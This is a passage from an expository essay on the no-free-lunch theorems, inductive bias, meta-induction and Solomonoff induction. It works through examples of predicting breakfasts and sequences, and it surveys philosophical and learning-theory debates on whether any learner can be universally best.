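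Each column of the breakfast table is one algorithm's list. If the only possible histories are TTT and NNN, and they are equally likely, "same as yesterday" averages 0.5 mistakes over the three days, "always T" averages 1.5, and "opposite of yesterday" averages 2.5. If the only possible histories are instead TNT and NTN, again equally likely, "opposite of yesterday" averages 0.5 and "same as yesterday" averages 2.5. If all eight histories are equally likely, every predictor averages 1.5.

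Both of these worlds are far from uniform, yet they favour opposite predictors. As Wolpert stresses, knowing that the real world is not uniform doesn't help us choose an algorithm unless we also know how it departs from uniformity. Averaging over all possible distributions with equal weight doesn't help either, because each problem then gets the same total weight and all algorithms again perform equally well on average.

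Algorithms with equal averages can still differ in a direct comparison. "Same as yesterday" beats "always T" by two mistakes in NNN, but "always T" never beats it by more than one. Wolpert and Macready call these differences "head-to-head" distinctions. Wolpert speculates that they might explain why cross-validation is preferable to its opposite, but nobody has shown this.

### Results that use no average

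Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls results like Wolpert's "measure-relative", because they hold only for certain ways of weighting the situations. "Absolute" results need no weighting. The best-known example is in the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. It concerns yes-or-no classification from a sample of *m* examples, where *m* is less than half the number of possible cases. For every learner, there is a learning situation in which:

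- some rule labels every case correctly, and
- the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of ending up with an error of 1/8 or more.

Error here means the probability of mislabelling a newly drawn case, whether or not it was in the sample, so the theorem holds without excluding the seen cases. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checked version of the proof.

In the proof, we choose 2*m* cases, make them equally likely and consider all 2^(2*m*) ways to label them. A sample of *m* examples leaves at least *m* of these cases unseen. For any unseen case, we can pair each labelling with the one that differs from it only there. The learner gets the same data from both, so it gives the same answer, which is right for one labelling and wrong for the other. Averaged over the labellings, it therefore gets half of the unseen cases wrong. The unseen cases are at least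 half of all the cases, so its overall error averages at least 1/4. The error can't be below average for every labelling, so for at least one labelling the learner's expected error is at least 1/4.

The 1/7 follows from the error being at most 1. If errors above 1/8 occur with probability *q*, the expected error is at most *q* + (1 − *q*)/8, which reaches 1/4 only if *q* is at least 1/7.

This proof averages uniformly over labellings only to show that a bad one exists, so its conclusion holds even if the labellings are not equally likely. The lower bound on error rises as the sample covers a smaller share of the cases. If the sample covers at most a tenth of them, the expected error on the worst labelling is at least 9/20, which is close to guessing.

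Another learner does well in the same situation. The simplest example always gives the correct labelling for that situation, whatever data it sees. A learner can also succeed without starting with the answer. Suppose it has a list of 1,000 rules that includes the correct one, and it picks any rule that fits its data. With 71 examples, it has at least a 6/7 chance of an error no greater than 1/8. This success depends on the list, and if there are enough possible cases, the theorem guarantees another situation in which the same learner does badly.

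Belot proves absolute results about predicting endless sequences of 0s and 1s. The learner sees one bit at a time and predicts the next. It succeeds on a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point.

Each learner has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite prediction. If the learner predicts every bit correctly after some point, its twin gets all of those bits wrong, so the two never succeed on the same sequence.

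Belot also proves "better-but-no-best" results. For any learner and any sequence on which it fails, we can build a new learner that succeeds on that sequence and on everything the original could learn. The new learner starts by copying the original's predictions, and after each mistake it switches between copying the original and predicting the chosen sequence. On a sequence that the original eventually gets right, the new learner can't keep making mistakes for ever, because it would keep returning to the original, which makes no mistakes on that sequence after some point. The same reasoning applies to the chosen sequence. The new learner is strictly better than the old one, but it too fails on some sequences, so we can keep improving it in the same way without ever reaching a best learner.

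Every learner must fail on some infinite sequences, because there are uncountably many of them and it can succeed on only countably many, meaning that one could number those 1, 2, 3 and so on. When a learner succeeds, its predictions after its last mistake match the rest of the sequence, so the finite stretch of data up to that point determines the whole sequence. There are only countably many finite stretches.

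The problem remains under a more forgiving standard, which lets a learner make mistakes forever as long as their share of its predictions shrinks towards zero. Each learner then succeeds on uncountably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. But Belot shows that the successes are still rare in a topological sense, which he explains with a game. Two players take turns adding a finite block of bits to a sequence, and the second player wants the learner to fail. On each turn, the second player can keep adding bits that the learner predicts wrongly until at least half of its predictions so far are mistakes. The first player cannot stop this from recurring, so the share of mistakes does not shrink to zero. This kind of rarity doesn't imply low probability, so most of the sequences a given learner actually meets could still be ones it can handle.

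These failures occur even on sequences that a computer can generate, not only on bizarre ones that no physical process could produce. Belot quotes an argument for this from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any learner that a computer can run, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what the learner predicts. A computer can generate this sequence by running the learner and reversing each prediction, and a second program can predict it perfectly in the same way. Belot also proves absolute results for learners that give probabilities instead of definite predictions.

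### What premise 4 needs

Some learners in Belot's setting are strictly better than others, so the claim that there is no best learner differs from the claim that all learners are equal. Premise 4, that any pattern fits some domains and not others, needs only the first claim. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that claim for data-only learners, which are fixed rules that turn data into conclusions with no other input. For each data-only learner, there is a situation in which it does badly and another data-only learner does well. The argument calls every learner bounded in the same sense.

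The absolute results therefore support premise 4 more securely than the averages do. Anyone who rejects the uniform weighting can set aside the conclusion that all learners are equal. To avoid the absolute results, they would have to rule out the situations in which a learner fails, not just call them unlikely.

The range of possible situations matters. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that some artificial problems do have a universal learner. If the only possibilities were that all breakfasts are tasty or all are bad, predicting "same as yesterday" would never be wrong after the first day, and no predictor could improve on that. The theorems support premise 4 for learners that face a wide range of possible situations, but they do not show how often the situations in which a learner does badly occur.

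| Theorem | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wolpert; Schaffer | With equal weight on all situations and a count of wrong answers as the error, all learners have the same average error on unseen cases | Whether equal weight describes the actual world |
| Wolpert and Macready | Over all functions on a finite set, all search algorithms have the same average performance for a given number of new points | Which algorithm suits a particular class of problems |
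| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | Every learner whose sample is smaller than half the possible cases does badly in some situation where another learner does well | How often such situations arise |
| Belot, evil twin | Every learner has a counterpart that succeeds only on sequences where it fails | Which of the two suits the sequences that actually occur |
| Belot, better-but-no-best | For every learner there is another that succeeds on everything it does and more | Whether the extra sequences matter in practice |

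## Whether the theorems matter in a world with regularities

Some of the no-free-lunch theorems assume that every learning situation is equally likely, and critics object that in the actual world some are more likely than others. Rao, Gordon and Spears made this objection in 1995 in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, the cases a learner has seen can't help it predict the rest, so it is unsurprising, and not very interesting, that all learners do equally well.

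### A universe in which nobody can learn

Giving every situation equal weight is itself a strong opinion. Over 1,000 mornings there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories of tasty and bad breakfasts. Someone who thinks they are all equally likely must be more than 99.8% sure that between 450 and 550 of the breakfasts will be tasty. After 999 tasty breakfasts in a row, the same person must still give the next one a 1/2 probability of being tasty.

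Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this observation to George Boole in 1854. Carnap objected in 1950 that past experience never influences expectations under such a weighting. In *Meta-Induction* (2020), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz describes Wolpert's theorem as a generalization of Carnap's result.

People discussing artificial intelligence online often make a simpler form of the objection, that a learner needs to succeed in only one world. In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, Steven Byrnes imagines a function whose output for each input comes from a separate roll of a die. Knowing some of the outputs doesn't help in guessing the others. He argues that planning and inventing technology are nothing like guessing die rolls, so the theorem has basically no bearing on how capable a machine could be at them. The explainer site AISafety.info likewise points out that a generally intelligent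 machine would have to perform well only in our universe, which has a lot of structure.

This seems right as a reply to anyone who thinks the theorems rule out very capable machines. But it is compatible with premise 4, because a system that succeeds by exploiting the structure of our universe has a bias that suits that structure. Different situations within one universe can also require different biases. For example, someone may have oiled the red blocks on one table but not on another. A commenter on Byrnes's post adds that a learner facing an equal or stronger opponent should plan for the worst case. An opponent who knows how the learner generalizes can look for cases the learner will get wrong, even if those cases are otherwise rare.

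The forum post *Does the Telephone Theorem give us a free lunch?* calls the no-free-lunch theorem almost completely irrelevant in practice, but argues that a theory of learning should explain why anyone can learn anything in our particular universe. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real-world data are disproportionately simple, which may be part of the explanation.

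### Who owes a reason

Wolpert agrees that the real world is not uniform, but thinks that this alone does not justify using any particular learner. In a 1996 passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, he says the user must show that the true distribution of situations favours the chosen learner. He adds that, for any two learners, as many distributions favour one as the other, so the uniform distribution is the average case rather than a pathological one.

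Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only repeats the problem at a higher level, because averaging uniformly over distributions needs as much defence as averaging uniformly over situations. They also think Wolpert's critics were wrong to accept the burden of proof. Rao and colleagues, for example, conjectured that our world has strong regularities and left it to physicists to find out which. The conjecture is plausible, but it isn't the formal justification Wolpert wanted.

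Sterkenburg and Grünwald would ask Wolpert why we should assign probabilities to learning situations at all. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, choosing a uniform distribution needs a defence, as any other choice would. If they are physical chances, someone has to explain what process generates learning situations. Wolpert once suggested that a sufficiently competent physicist could calculate the distribution from the laws of nature, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to believe that such a distribution exists or would be uniform.

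Even if a person who knows nothing should weigh all possibilities equally, their predictions depend on what counts as a possibility. Over three mornings there are eight histories, but only four possible totals of tasty breakfasts (0, 1, 2 or 3). If the totals are equally likely, TTT has a probability of 1/4, while TTN, TNT and NTT share another 1/4 between them. The probability of a third tasty breakfast after two is therefore 3/4, instead of the 1/2 it would be if the histories were equally likely. The choice of what to count also affects how well the three breakfast predictors do.

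| Predictor | Average mistakes if all histories are equally likely | Average mistakes if all totals are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Same as yesterday | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| Always T | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Opposite of yesterday | 1.5 | 1.83 |

In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) says he does not treat the uniform average even as a description of ignorance. If the average is just a mathematical tool, the theorems show only that we must assume something about the world to prove that one learner performs better on average than another on unseen cases. That leaves open the possibility that all learners are equal in our world, but does not establish it.

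### Which sets of problems still give the result

For search, closure under permutation settles exactly which sets of equally likely functions still give all algorithms the same average performance.

Suppose there are four locations, each high or low, which makes 16 landscapes. Rearranging a landscape doesn't change how many locations are high, so the landscapes fall into five groups, one for each number of high locations from zero to four. Any landscape can be rearranged into any other in its group, so a closed set must include all of a group or none of it. That leaves 2⁵ − 1 = 31 closed sets out of 65,535, not counting the empty set. With eight locations, only 511 of about 10⁷⁷ sets are closed. Igel and Toussaint give the general formula in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

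According to *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009), many researchers concluded that the theorems matter little for practical search because realistic sets of problems are so unlikely to be closed under permutation. Counting the closed sets supports this conclusion only weakly, since it treats every set of problems as equally likely, and the original objection to the theorems was to this kind of uniform weighting. Igel and Toussaint recognize this weakness and ask whether the few closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice.

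Igel and Toussaint make a better argument in an earlier paper, *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. They point out that real search problems usually have some notion of neighbouring points, and limits on how sharply values change between neighbours. For example, in a set of terrain maps, heights might run from 0 to 1,000 metres, with no two adjacent squares differing by more than 100 metres. Rearranging the squares can put the highest peak next to the lowest valley, which gives a map outside the set. Because the set is not closed under rearrangement, some algorithms do better on it than others, by some measure of performance.

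Igel and Toussaint also cover the case in which some functions are more likely than others. All search algorithms then have the same average performance if and only if any two functions that are rearrangements of each other are equally likely. Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions*, proves an equivalent condition, which is that all unseen points must be equally likely to have any given value, whatever the searcher has seen so far.

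In Streeter's example, a searcher samples 1,000 points from each of two regions and finds an average value of 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other. If the condition holds, the searcher has to treat this difference as a coincidence and has no reason to look in the better region next.

A world can have regularities and still meet this condition. If every total number of tasty breakfasts is equally likely, a run of good ones is evidence that the next will be good. But it is equally strong evidence about every remaining morning, so someone choosing which morning to try would have no reason to prefer one. Regularities help a searcher only if they distinguish some unseen points from others. Streeter also cautions that when the condition fails, some algorithms must differ on some measure of performance, but none of them need beat random search.

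### Local assumptions

A learner may not need an assumption about the world as a whole. Some philosophers hold a *local* view, on which each induction depends on particular facts about its subject. John Norton's material theory of induction, a well-known version, rejects universal rules of induction. In the example of copper and third sons, we can generalize from one piece of copper to others because samples of the same element tend to share their electrical properties, but no similar fact connects one man's birth order with that of the other men in the room.

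We know such facts from earlier inductions, which themselves depended on other facts. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore doubt that Norton can escape scepticism about induction. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds this regress less troubling than resting all of induction on one enormous, untestable assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this resolves the problem, but they agree that the local view is closer to how inquiry works. A chemist whose inference is challenged will usually defend the purity of the sample rather than the uniformity of nature. Marc Lange disagrees that inductions always rest on local facts, and cites cases from the history of science where researchers had very little theory to draw on.

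Norton rejects general rules, even Bayesian ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep general rules but let them take local assumptions as an input. The theorems cover data-only learners, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald also describe *model-dependent* learners, which take both data and a *model*, an explicit set of assumptions chosen for the case at hand, such as a prior or a hypothesis class.

One simple model-dependent method takes a list of rules from the user and picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. For the blocks, the list could contain rules about shape or rules about colour, and the method itself favours neither. The method and the chosen list together form a data-only learner, so the theorems apply to the combination. That learner will do badly in some situations where the same method with another list would do well.

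Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that method and bias can't be crisply separated in deep learning, which trains large neural networks. These networks can represent almost any continuous function, and much of the bias comes from the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit the data.

### Cross-validation against its opposite

A model-dependent method has no domain of its own, but we can still ask how well it uses the model it is given. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call an answer to this question a *model-relative* justification, and they use one to argue for cross-validation over anti-cross-validation.

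They analyse a simple version, in which the user trains each of *m* candidate methods on half of *n* examples and tests them on the other half. If the examples are independent draws from one source, the expected error of cross-validation on a new example satisfies

expected error ≤ (expected error of the best candidate) + √(ln *m* / *n*).

With 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, the last term is about 0.021. If the best candidate has an expected error of 10%, the one chosen by cross-validation will have an average error of at most about 12.1%. This bound holds whatever the source of the examples.

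The same proof, applied in reverse, shows that anti-cross-validation's expected error is within 2.1 percentage points of the worst candidate's. If the worst candidate has an expected error of 40%, anti-cross-validation will have an average error of at least 37.9%. It can beat cross-validation only if the best and worst candidates are less than about 4.3 points apart, in which case the choice between them hardly matters.

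This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem. Under the uniform average, all 100 candidates are expected to be wrong about half the time, so choosing among them gains nothing. In a world where some of the candidates are useful, cross-validation tends to find them, while anti-cross-validation tends to avoid them. The justification doesn't establish whether the list contains a useful candidate, which depends on the user's assumptions.

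Wolpert has a serious objection to guarantees of this kind. He thinks they condition on the wrong thing, because they fix the true situation and average over the data it might have produced, whereas a scientist has one set of data and wants to learn about the situation. The guarantees also usually count errors on all cases, while his theorem counts only errors on unseen ones.

His 2021 paper gives an example with two candidates, one that always predicts the more common answer in the data and one that always predicts the less common answer. Suppose all six kinds of block seen so far are stable and the two unseen kinds are not. Cross-validation chooses the first candidate, which gets both unseen kinds wrong, while anti-cross-validation chooses the second, which gets both right.

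The two ways of counting rarely differ much, however, when there are many possible cases, and we can learn very little from the formula about a sample of six. With thousands of random draws from a large range of cases, the unseen cases are very unlikely to reverse the pattern in the seen ones. This assumes that the draws are random and the source stays the same. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that one could call this assumption a further bias, or "meta-bias", which comes from how the user set up the problem. Cross-validation is therefore justified relative to a list of candidates and an assumption about sampling. Wolpert is right that neither comes from the data alone, but someone who accepts both still has more reason to use cross-validation than its opposite.

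### Following the best method so far

Schurz tries to do without even the sampling assumption. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), he defends *meta-induction*, which bases predictions on the track records of other prediction methods.

The simplest version copies whichever method has done best so far, but it can be wrong every time even when each method is right half the time. Suppose one forecaster is right on odd days and another on even days, and we copy the second whenever they are tied. They start tied, so on day 1 we copy the second and are wrong. The first is now ahead, so on day 2 we copy the first and are wrong again. The forecasters are then tied once more, and the pattern repeats.

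Schurz therefore favours versions that blend the forecasts, giving more weight to methods with better records than the blend's own. As the number of predictions grows, the blend's average success comes to match or exceed that of the best available method. This guarantee requires no prior because it holds for every possible sequence of events.

Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, describes a two-step justification of induction. The first step is the mathematical guarantee. The second is the observation that ordinary induction has had the best track record so far, so meta-induction supports using it. If the argument works, it avoids Hume's circle, because mathematics rather than earlier inductions justifies trusting track records.

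*A Priori Advantages of Meta-Induction and the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2017), by Schurz and Paul Thorn, addresses the apparent conflict between the guarantee and Wolpert's theorem. The two results are compatible because, if all sequences are equally likely, each method will almost certainly be right about half the time in the long run. The best available method is then no better than the others, so matching it gains nothing. Schurz accepts the theorem, and in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) he uses it against the claim that far more sequences are friendly to induction than unfriendly to it.

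Wolpert does not dispute the mathematics either. He calls Schurz's guarantee a "head-to-head" distinction between learners with equal average performance. He argues that, on conventional accounts of rational decision, such a distinction is no reason to prefer one learner over another, and that Schurz has therefore not solved Hume's problem. He adds that the guarantee is weak for real science, where researchers compare only a few theories and do not switch between them after every observation.

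Wolpert also takes Schurz to recommend a prior that makes all frequencies equally likely, so that every total number of tasty breakfasts has the same probability. He objects that statistical physics successfully gives equal weight to detailed patterns instead. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that this misreads him and that meta-induction is not tied to any prior. His reply seems correct. The guarantee for meta-induction holds for each sequence separately and uses no prior, so the objection from physics would count only against someone who recommended a particular prior.

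Sterkenburg also argued that meta-induction could at most justify predictions about the near future, not general laws. Schurz's 2024 paper tries to extend the justification to generalizations.

Even if Schurz is right about Hume, meta-induction's guarantee is relative to the methods available to it, much as cross-validation's is relative to a list of candidates. Suppose the only methods are "always T" and "same as yesterday", and breakfasts alternate between tasty (T) and bad. "Always T" is right half the time and "same as yesterday" is wrong every day after the first, so meta-induction, which blends them, will end up right about half the time. "Opposite of yesterday" would be right every day after the first. Adding it to the pool fixes this case, but Belot's results also apply to the enlarged learner, as long as it is a fixed rule for turning data into predictions.

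### Equivalence and the need for a bias

Without a good reason for the uniform weighting, we have no grounds to claim that all learners are equivalent in our world. Learners still need a bias, because the absolute results do not depend on that weighting, and the regularities of the actual world favour only learners whose biases match them. To avoid premise 4, a critic would have to find a regularity that holds in every situation worth considering, and a learner whose bias matches it.

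## Whether a preference for simplicity can be a universal bias

Computability may be a regularity that holds in every situation worth considering. If a computer could in principle calculate everything that happens, then every sequence of observations is the output of some program, and a learner able to detect any program's pattern would eventually succeed everywhere. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a learner in 1964. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, considers all programs at once and gives more weight to shorter ones. It is a serious challenge to premise 4 because a single bias would suit every computable world.

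### Mixing a few predictors

The method extends a simpler one that mixes a few predictors. Suppose someone wants to know how probable it is that each breakfast will be tasty (T) or not (N). They consider four predictors and give each a weight before the first morning:

- "always T", with weight 1/2
- "always N", with weight 1/4
- "alternate, starting with T", with weight 1/8
- "50% every morning", with weight 1/8

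The first three predictors give each of their predictions a probability of 1. The mixture's probability for a history is the sum of the predictors' probabilities for it, each multiplied by that predictor's weight. Only the last two predictors give the history TN a probability above zero, so its probability under the mixture is 1/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/4 = 5/32. The probability of T on the first morning is 11/16, so the probability of a bad breakfast after one tasty one is 5/32 ÷ 11/16, or about 23%.

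A standard way to score such predictions is *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability given to what happened. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, one bit if it was 1/2, and ten bits if it was 1/1,024. If breakfasts alternate, the mixture performs as follows.

| Morning | Result | Probability the mixture gave it | Total loss so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 69% | 0.54 |
| 2 | N | 23% | 2.68 |
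| 3 | T | 90% | 2.83 |
| 4 | N | 94% | 2.91 |

The total never reaches 3 bits, however long the alternation continues. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives the general reason. Suppose a predictor has weight *w* and gave the whole history a probability of *P*. The mixture's probability is a sum that includes *w* × *P*, and none of the other terms is negative, so it is at least *w* × *P*. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

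mixture's total loss ≤ predictor's total loss + log₂(1/*w*).

In the example, "alternate" loses nothing and has weight 1/8, so the mixture loses at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The bound holds for every history and does not grow with the number of predictions.

### All programs at once

Solomonoff induction uses the same formula, but with every program in the mixture. We first choose a universal computer, which is one that can run any program, and write its programs in a prefix-free code. A program of *L* bits then gets a weight of 2^(−*L*), as any codeword of that length would. The probability of a history *x* is then

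M(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

This is also the probability of getting an output that begins with *x* if we choose the program's bits by tossing a fair coin.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates the weighting with two short Python programs. One prints 0 forever and takes two lines. The other prints ten 0s and then 1s forever, which takes a counter and a second loop. Both fit a record of ten 0s, but the first is shorter, so the weighting makes 0 more likely as the next bit.

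A predictor with a 1,000-bit program can beat Solomonoff induction by at most 1,000 bits in total. Over a million predictions, that averages at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction. Over the first 1,000 predictions, the bound is uninformative, because always predicting 50% also loses at most 1,000 bits.

For processes that involve chance, Solomonoff induction's predictions also converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, provided that a program could calculate those probabilities. Solomonoff induction can even succeed in some cases where no program could. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is an incomputable number. The method still works here because its mixture includes predictors for fractions as close to this number as we like.

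The assumption that nature is computable in general may be false, and Sterkenburg considers it hard to evaluate. One defence of Solomonoff induction does not need it. If people can only use computable methods, a mixture of all computable predictors will do almost as well as any method they could use, whatever nature is like. This resembles Hans Reichenbach's argument that induction will succeed if any method can, and Schurz's case for meta-induction.

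### Putnam's diagonal argument

The trouble with this defence is that the mixture is not itself a computable method. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that this problem is unavoidable. He was criticizing Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction, and he set out two conditions that a universal method should meet:

1. It eventually detects every computable pattern.
2. It is computable.

No computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence, because a program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction, as in the argument that Belot quotes. If the predictor gives probabilities, the program outputs a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%, so the predictor's log loss is at least one bit on each prediction.

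The sequence can be simple. Neth points out that the one that defeats "50% every time" is 0 repeated for ever. For the mixture of four breakfast predictors, it is one bad breakfast followed by tasty ones for ever (if we settle ties in favour of T). The mixture gives the first result a probability of 31% and the second 10%. After that, only "50% every morning" is still compatible with the history, so the mixture's prediction is 50% every time.

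Solomonoff induction meets the first condition, so it can't meet the second. Some programs run for ever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all. We can approximate M(*x*) by running more programs for longer, and in the version made rigorous by Leonid Levin these estimates only rise towards the true value. But a prediction is the ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall. Sterkenburg explains that someone who stops at a given point can't be sure the latest estimate of the prediction is better than the one before. If they stop by a rule a computer could follow, they have a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

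Premise 4 therefore still holds for any computable learner. Solomonoff induction covers all computable worlds only because it is not itself computable.

### The choice of machine

Even as an ideal, Solomonoff induction depends on which universal computer we choose, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Neth contrasts "natural" machines with "gruesome" ones. On a gruesome machine, "ten 0s, then 1s" might be a single built-in instruction, while printing 0 forever takes a longer program. A learner that uses this machine will expect a 1 after ten 0s. Goodman's riddle raises the same problem about the choice of vocabulary.

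The usual reply is that any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter, a program of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore changes the bound on the extra loss only by a constant, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that the method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine. But the constant can be very large. With a 1,000-bit interpreter, the weight of a hypothesis can differ between two machines by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of machine can produce any probability distribution over sequences of a given finite length. So the long-run guarantee gives a gemologist with a finite number of observations no reason to expect green rather than grue.

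Neth argues that the standard replies to two problems with Solomonoff induction conflict. The first problem is that its predictions depend on the choice of universal machine, and defenders reply that all versions almost surely converge as data accumulate. The second is that it is not computable, and defenders reply that we can use computable approximations. But these approximations need not converge with each other, since Putnam's argument implies that each gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and that sequence may differ from one approximation to another.

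Two predictors can disagree permanently even if they see the same data. For example, one might be certain that every bit will be 0, while the other gives each bit a 50% chance of being 0. However many 0s they observe, the first gives "all the remaining bits will be 0" a probability of 1, and the second gives it a probability of 0. We could require all acceptable approximations to agree on which sequences are possible, but that would rule out some computable patterns in advance.

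A defender could reply that their real probabilities are the incomputable ones and the approximation is only a tool for reporting them. Neth doubts that any physical agent could hold probabilities it cannot compute or act on. This doubt seems right, at least if the agent's probabilities are supposed to explain what it does.

### Simplicity from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that "simple" has no absolute meaning, and propose measuring it relative to the information a learner already has. Their example with the numbers from 0 to 18 shows how this works. There, *f*(*x*) = *x* and a cubic both fit the observations at 4, 8 and 11, but they predict 0 and 9 for the input 0. We can write the cubic as

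*x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11).

The product is zero at each of the three observed inputs, so the cubic equals *x* there. At 0 the product is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, which leaves a remainder of 9 after division by 19.

Written this way, the cubic's formula contains the three observed inputs. There are 969 ways to choose three different numbers from 0 to 18, and each gives a cubic of the same form. Suppose a learner weights these cubics equally and gives *f*(*x*) = *x* as much weight as all of them together. Only one of the cubics fits the three observations, so afterwards the learner favours *f*(*x*) = *x* by 969 to 1. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly argue that a learner can easily pick out *f*(*x*) = *x* after the first observation, but has no accessible way to pick out this particular cubic before seeing all three.

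This argument assumes that the learner starts with ordinary arithmetic. If its language had a single symbol for the cubic, it would need the numbers 4, 8 and 11 to define *x*. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore include the learner's language and everything else it can consult in its *information vantage point*. They measure how accessible something is by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. For example, "Text of Hamlet" is enough for someone who has memorized the play, but someone who hasn't and has no copy would need the full text.

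Formally, the vantage point is a universal computer that can consult a store of background information, *q*. Let M^*q* be Solomonoff induction on this computer. Let *p* be the code of a rival predictor and *x* the data. Their theorem is that

loss of M^*q* on *x* − loss of the rival on *x* ≤ MI^*q*(*p* : *x*) + a constant.

MI^*q*(*p* : *x*) is the information that *p* contains about *x* beyond what is in *q*. It is defined as log₂ of M^(*p*,*q*)(*x*) ÷ M^*q*(*x*), where M^(*p*,*q*) is the same method with access to both *p* and *q*. The constant depends only on the computer.

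The proof starts from the difference in losses, which is log₂ of the ratio of the rival's probability for *x* to M^*q*(*x*). If we replace the rival with a Solomonoff predictor that can read *p*, the probability of *x* falls by at most a constant factor, because that predictor's mixture includes the rival. If we then let it read *q* as well, the probability again falls by at most a constant factor, because it can ignore *q*. The difference in losses is therefore at most log₂(M^(*p*,*q*)(*x*) ÷ M^*q*(*x*)) plus a constant.

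Suppose we want to predict 100 evenly matched games to be played next year, and *q* contains nothing useful about them. A rival with the results stored in its code would lose nothing, while M^*q* would lose about 100 bits. This fits the theorem, since the rival's code contains about 100 bits of information about the results. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program cannot be expected to create much information of this kind, even if it uses random numbers. So no one could write the rival's code on purpose without already knowing the results.

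The theorem improves on the earlier bound, which depends on the length of the rival's program. If a rival contained an endless string of random digits unrelated to the games, its program would be infinitely long and the earlier bound would be useless, but the new bound would still be small.

This is probably the best available account of why a preference for short programs is reasonable, but it does not make the preference independent of the learner. Someone whose books all use "green" has a different *q* from someone whose books all use "grue", and the two may make different predictions from the same emeralds. Merely adding information to *q* doesn't solve this problem. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. Unless someone had arranged the library to favour certain books, it would be useless as background information, because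 directions to a particular book would be as complex as the book itself.

They say that any method that makes meaningful predictions must start with a bias, and that we can't be sure M^*q* will predict accurately. Their theorem compares it only with rivals, and M^*q* is as incomputable as the original.

### Whether simplicity does the work

Critics also question whether simplicity explains Solomonoff induction's success. The derivation for the breakfast mixture works for any positive weights, whether or not they favour simple predictors. Sterkenburg argues that the same is true of Solomonoff induction, whose reliability comes from giving some weight to every predictor in its pool. He shows that we can define the same family of methods without mentioning short programs.

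Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable in one sense. The weights of infinitely many programs can't add up to more than 1, so only finitely many can have a weight above any given positive level, and very long programs must mostly have tiny weights. But a particular long program can still have a large weight.

Daniel Herrmann criticizes a different argument for simplicity in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard framework for proving that a learner is likely to have low error. Some computer scientists use a theorem from this framework to argue for Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. Herrmann proves a very similar theorem that, interpreted the same way, would support preferring complex hypotheses.

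Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that he leaves out essential features of Occam algorithms, and that no "anti-Occam" algorithm is possible once these are included. They still describe Occam algorithms as a pragmatic basis for practical methods rather than an epistemic justification of Occam's razor. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) offers a qualified justification, which concerns the simplicity of a hypothesis class rather than of a single hypothesis and is relative to the class the user has chosen.

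Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" for induction, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends a similar view. Sterkenburg objects that the standard gives very little guidance. For any computable predictor, some choice of universal machine and limit on running time makes it count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Advice to approximate the ideal is therefore little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible. Choosing between approximations would require reasons for favouring particular patterns, and those would be reasons for an ordinary inductive bias.

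Ebtekar and colleagues still think there is evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Given Sterkenburg's objection, the useful question is which functions these systems favour.

### What neural networks favour

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that training adjusts. Goldblum and colleagues examined whether several kinds of network have a preference for simplicity and whether real data has a matching simplicity.

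Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks as compressors to measure the simplicity of data. If a recipient has a set of images but not their labels, we can send a compressed network that predicts the labels, along with corrections for its errors. For well-known image collections, and for most of the tabular datasets they tried, the network, corrections and decompression program together took much less space than a plain list of the labels. Randomly chosen labels would almost never compress like this. They also prove that if the labels are random and the dataset is large enough, a network of limited size will almost certainly do little better than guessing.

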